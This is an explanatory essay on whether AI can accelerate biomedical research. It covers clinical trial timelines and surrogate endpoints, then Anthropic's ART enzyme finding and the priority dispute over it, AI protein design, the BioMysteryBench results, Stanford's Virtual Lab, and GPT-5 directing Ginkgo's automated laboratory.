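If the outcome appears within a year, the stronger drug cuts the trial from more than four years to just over one, close to Amodei's estimate of about one year per drug. But if the outcome takes five years to appear, the trial still takes more than five years, even with one-sixteenth as many patients.

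Small trials also tend to miss rare harms. If none of 25 treated patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will have the side effect, researchers need to treat about 3,000 without seeing a case. A drug for dying patients might win approval without that evidence, but a pill that healthy people take for decades to prevent Alzheimer's probably should not.

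### The COVID vaccines

Amodei's example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. Nine months is right for emergency authorisation. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Full approval took until January 2022.

These vaccines worked extremely well, but even an excellent product needs a large trial when the outcome it prevents is rare. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people, and their main result depended on 170 cases of COVID, 162 in the placebo group and eight among the vaccinated. The vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, yet its standardised effect was only about 0.1, because nearly everyone in both groups stayed well during the trial.

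The trials were fast because the virus was spreading quickly and people became ill within days of catching it. Governments had also paid for manufacturing before the results came in, and regulators reviewed the data as it arrived. This supports Amodei's view that money and urgency can remove much of the usual delay, though in this case they did so without powerful AI. His two months would have been very tight, because Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, leaving about a month to recruit volunteers, count infections and watch for side effects.

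Ordinary drugs take much longer than a year. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Faster, Please! puts development as a whole at 10 to 15 years. Getting each drug through in one year would mean cutting the regulatory stage alone, which usually includes three phases of trials, by a factor of seven or eight.

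### Outcomes that take years to appear

Amodei repeated the one-year estimate in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The most direct reply comes from Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and more common. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she argues that he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with how long it takes. A better drug is more likely to pass, but the sponsor must still recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome.

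Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers already have the accurate laboratory model that Scannell wants, a rat without ovaries. Final-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies typically have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. A drug that prevented nearly every fracture could be tested on fewer people, so Amodei's argument still has some force. But researchers would have to wait for enough fractures in the comparison group.

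Ageing is even harder, because proving that a drug extends life could take decades, far longer than the 5 to 10 years Amodei allows. He hopes for surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters, such as a blood test that reliably tracks ageing. Surrogates also strongly affect investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which blood cancers, where regulators usually accept surrogates, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours, where they do so only about half the time.

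But a surrogate needs evidence of its own. AI could search the records of people whom doctors have followed for decades and find a marker that predicts who dies early, but that would not prove that a drug which improves the marker also extends life. In the late 1980s, a large trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack and were expected to save lives. Patients who took them were more likely to die. Teslo says that qualifying bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years, and she blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process more than the science.

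By June 2026 Amodei had moved some way towards his critics. He wrote that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload this system", and asked regulators to set standards for accepting simulations, toxicity predictions and new surrogates. He and Teslo now agree that better drugs alone are not enough. He puts more weight on replacing tests with AI, while she wants many more small, early trials in people, partly because AI will need the data to design better drugs. She points to Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a separate review by the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

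### Engineers and evolved systems

Lowe has a more general objection, which he calls the Andy Grove fallacy. In 2007 Grove, the former chief executive of Intel, complained that drug companies lacked the urgency of chipmakers. Lowe replied that engineers designed the chip but nobody designed the cell, and that people should not expect to learn how an evolved system works as quickly as they can improve something they built. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* that Amodei, speaking at an Anthropic event on 30 June, said he basically agreed with Lowe about the complexity of biology. But Amodei expects AI to make sense of that complexity, which earlier engineering tools could not do, though he said he couldn't be confident of it.

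Drug company executives disagree. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed the idea of AI curing 90% of diseases within seven years as "complete BS". Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and he said that none had independently produced a working drug. This is useful evidence about the tools those companies were selling, but weaker evidence against Amodei's prediction, which is about powerful AI.

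Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led the research behind Novo Nordisk's obesity drug Wegovy, has a view closer to Amodei's. She appeared with him at the June event and said that understanding drugs and their targets better would mean fewer failures and smarter trials. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer by itself but will be a critical part of curing all disease. Neither endorsed a date in these remarks, and Knudsen thought people would have to keep listening to Lowe for probably another ten years.

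## How much of a biologist's work has AI done so far?

A biologist chooses a question, designs a study to answer it, runs the study, interprets the result and sometimes invents a new method. Amodei's virtual biologist would do all five tasks. By late 2026, AI systems had designed studies and interpreted data with little help, but people still chose nearly all the questions and did most of the laboratory work. The table shows who did what in five prominent projects.

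| Project | Choosing the question | Designing the study | Running it | Interpreting the result | Inventing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems | People chose the type of enzyme; AI chose which oddities to follow up | AI planned the search | AI searched the data; people did the laboratory tests | AI picked out the findings; people interpreted the tests | None so far |
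| Anthropic's design of proteins that bind to targets | People | AI, following long instructions | AI did the computing; two outside firms made and tested the proteins | AI ranked its designs; the firms measured them | None; AI used existing software |
| BioMysteryBench, a set of data puzzles | People | AI | AI, with no laboratory work | AI | None |
| Stanford's Virtual Lab | People | AI, with some guidance | People made and tested the proteins | Both | A new combination of existing software |
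| OpenAI's work with Ginkgo's automated laboratory | People | AI | Robots, with help from people | AI | A cheaper recipe for making a protein |

### An unfamiliar enzyme system

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and built a laboratory for it in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Anthropic, several of biology's most useful tools began when a scientist noticed something odd in nature. For example, the standard method for copying DNA is based on an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. The group wants to know whether general AI models can find such oddities systematically, which is close to a direct test of Amodei's view that more talent would bring more major discoveries. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists",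 who handle nothing that can infect people.

The group's first result, announced on 23 September, was a system it calls ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA, but a reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against phages, the viruses that infect them, but ART is found in the phages' own DNA.

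An array is a run of DNA where the same sequence repeats at regular intervals. In CRISPR, the bacterium copies the stretches between the repeats into RNA guides, which lead a cutting protein to matching viruses. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes ART as consisting of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so Anthropic says only the array and the partner gene are new.

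People gave the AI one written brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task and a second reviewed it, and they opened new tasks as they went. They gathered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

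An agent found ART while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, where it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". Before writing its report, it counted the copies, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers on them. Programs that detect repeated DNA have existed since the 1990s, so the pattern was easy to find once something looked there. It is more impressive that the agent looked without being told to and recognised that the pattern was worth pursuing. A good graduate student would do the same, but no student could read through as many candidates in a day.

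Human scientists then tested the system in the laboratory and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They also looked at published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after the phage infected a cell, up to 8% of its RNA consisted of these short RNAs, which suggests they do something for the phage. But the scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART does.

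Amodei nevertheless called ART a "Claude-led discovery" and suggested that it might be used for gene editing, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA, which is the basis for this hope. No experiment has shown ART editing anything, though CRISPR was also once known only as an odd DNA repeat of unknown purpose.

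### Who found it first?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same thing. His group had been studying these enzymes for four years. He was well placed to notice such a system because *UG/Abi*, an earlier paper by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, had described a large family of bacterial reverse transcriptases linked to defence against viruses.

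Mestre had also used Claude while finishing his doctorate, and his private account held unpublished research, including drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result "is essentially the same finding" as his, rather than just another study of similar proteins. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

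Anthropic denies having learned from Mestre's conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway. Anthropic did not reply when CNN asked for comment for its 8 October report. The paper by Anthropic's scientists appeared on 11 October on bioRxiv, a site where biologists post work before peer review.

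If the agents found the pattern independently, they took less than a day to reach a result that a specialist group had reached within four years. That would be an achievement even if they came second, and scientists often make the same discovery separately, as several did with CRISPR. If information from Mestre's drafts did reach the model, the agents may have retrieved the answer instead of finding it. Since his work is unpublished, outsiders can't yet compare it with the agents' result. Full logs of the agents' work and dated copies of his drafts would help to establish whether the agents found the pattern independently.

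Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The experts chose reverse transcriptases, a family that has produced useful tools before, and a database likely to contain new ones. Those choices may well have mattered more than any single step of the search. But Finkelstein's description is slightly ungenerous to the AI, because judging which of thousands of candidates looks odd is part of an expert's job.

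Other scientists mostly disputed the find's importance. Feng Zhang, who helped turn CRISPR into a tool and co-wrote Mestre's earlier paper, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further study. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and didn't show gene editing or explain how the system works. In a widely shared post endorsed by the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. By that standard ART isn't yet a discovery, and the remaining work is of a kind that people still have to do by hand.

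### Designing proteins

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a result that outside firms did test. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target and blocking it, so designing a minibinder resembles an early step in making a drug. Designing one has typically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

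Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote instructions about 30,000 tokens long (more than 20,000 words). While Claude worked, they only approved requests, such as for access to a website, and kept the computers running. Claude chose where on each target a binder should attach, generated candidate structures with specialist protein design programs, refined them and selected 30 designs per target. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

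Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic left out a sixteenth because the target protein clumped together and gave inconclusive data.

| Model and set-up | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, a separate 24-hour session for each target | 35.1% |
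| Typical protein design projects, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% |

Working on one target at a time raised the success rate, but those sessions could also use about three times as much computing in total. The comparison with typical projects isn't controlled either, because other groups worked on a different mix of targets. A fairer test is RBX1, a protein for which Adaptyv had held a design competition. Among designs for RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's bound to the protein, compared with 3.7% of the competitors', and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry.

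The results were uneven in ways Anthropic can't fully explain. Opus 4.8 designed binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. Several expert groups had struggled with this target, and Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, failed on it. None of 90 designs definitely bound to maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives binders little to attach to.

Claude did the work of a skilled computational biologist here, but it used specialist programs built on years of other people's research. To separate Claude's contribution from that of the programs, researchers would have to compare it with an expert, or a simple script, running the same programs for the same amount of time. Claude also never had to learn from a failed laboratory test, because the project ended when the measurements came back. A binder is only a first step toward a drug, which must also be safe, reach the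 right tissue and last long enough in the body. Minibinders also aren't a standard type of medicine.

### Interpreting data

The best evidence on interpretation comes from BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 problems that specialists wrote for Anthropic using real, often messy data. A typical problem gives the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of samples and asks which gene the experimenters disabled in one group. Each answer is based on a known fact about the samples, so a model can be right even if no person could have solved the problem from the data. Claude chooses its own methods and can download software and reference data.

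Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) reports that up to five experts tried each problem. Of the problems, 76 had at least one correct expert answer and the other 23 had none. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Mythos Preview was right 82.6% of the time on the first group. It averaged about 30% on the other 23, or roughly seven problems per attempt.

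Anthropic selected the 23 problems because the experts had failed at them, so the experts' score is zero by definition and the result doesn't show that Claude is superhuman. The Decoder notes that a larger or different panel might have solved a few. Claude's advantage seems to come partly from the breadth of its reading. It could combine facts about genes and cells that a person would have to gather from many databases, and it sometimes recognised a sequence on sight, much as the agent did with ART.

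Claude Opus 4.6 was also less consistent on the hard problems. Each model tried every problem five times. Of the easier problems it solved at least once, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86% at least four times. Of the harder problems it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice.

How much a model's unreliability matters depends on how easily someone can check its answers. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one right answer, but about eight of the ten answers would be wrong. In mathematics, a proof checker can discard the wrong ones with little effort. In biology, checking each answer may require an experiment, so unreliable answers create more laboratory work.

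A benchmark from outside Anthropic shows similar overall ability. The drug companies Genentech and Roche set 100 tasks in computational biology, and Opus 4.6 solved 81% of them, including 69% of the hardest.

Anthropic also tested Claude on routine chemistry by giving Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a compound to analyze. Claude finished in about 20 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It flagged four hydrogen signals as uncertain and proposed a standard follow-up test, which the laboratory had run independently. Given the results, Claude first reported that all four signals had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two. This was only one sample, but it shows a model proposing what to measure next, which a table of benchmark scores does not show.

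An AI's ability to choose a research question is harder to test. Anthropic let Mythos Preview pick its own analysis of the benchmark results, and it compared how repeatable the solutions were. The researchers thought the analysis was sound and pursued it further, but they found it a little boring because it refined their own question rather than raising a new one.

### Agents that lead a team, and robots that take instructions

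*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes a Stanford project in which an AI agent with the title of principal investigator led a team of other agents, including an immunologist, a computational biologist, a machine-learning specialist and a critic assigned to find mistakes. All of them ran on a general language model with different instructions. In meetings, each specialist contributed, the critic objected, and the lead agent summed up and made the decisions.

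The human researchers asked for proteins that would bind to new variants of the COVID virus. The agents decided to work with nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, and to modify four known ones instead of designing new ones. They also chose three existing programs and combined them into a procedure for proposing and scoring mutations. People then made and tested 92 of the designs. Two bound better to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original virus.

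People wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions, but that figure understates their role because they chose the problem and set the meeting agendas, and one line of an agenda can determine pages of discussion. The lead agent made some of the choices a principal investigator would make, such as who should be on the team and which approach to try. It did not decide what the laboratory should study, and it did not have to respond to failed experiments, since the laboratory tests came at the end.

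In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes connecting GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply, using the machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, software checked that the laboratory's robots could prepare them, and the robots ran the reactions and returned the measurements. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round.

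Over six rounds they tested about 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of the protein fell 40%, from $698 a gram, the best previous result, to $422. People still handled the ingredients and improved the laboratory procedures. The two companies ran the project and measured its results themselves, and each sells what the project demonstrated.

Of the five projects, this one comes closest to Amodei's picture of an AI that directs experiments, and it also produced an improved method. But the problem suited automation unusually well, because each reaction was small and quick, thousands could run side by side, and a single number measured success. The companies demonstrated the saving on one fluorescent protein that researchers often use for testing, so the saving may not carry over to other proteins. In a study of ageing mice, an AI would have far fewer rounds of experiments to learn from.

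### Early verdicts on Claude Science

Anthropic released Claude Science on 30 June 2026. It brings more than 60 scientific databases and computing tools into one workspace, where Claude can run analyses and connect to a laboratory's own data. Anthropic's staff used it for both the protein designs and the chemistry test. R&D World reported that at the launch the company also announced its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, partly to gain credibility with the drug companies it hopes to sell to.

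Anthropic says that scientists who tried Claude Science before its release used it for tasks such as analysing the gene activity of single cells, predicting protein structures and planning CRISPR experiments. On the day of the launch, Poltorak (2026), in *Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help speed up drug discovery*, asked eight scientists at Northeastern University about it. The optimistic verdict in the title was a forecast about a product that had just come out.

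The Allen Institute, a bioscience research nonprofit, had more limited hopes when it began working with Anthropic in February. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that the institute wanted agents for particular parts of research, such as data analysis that can take months, and did not plan to apply AI everywhere. Jonah Cool, who helps lead Anthropic's life sciences work, said at the time that agents would take over slow tasks and people would make the discoveries. Seven months later, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" ART.
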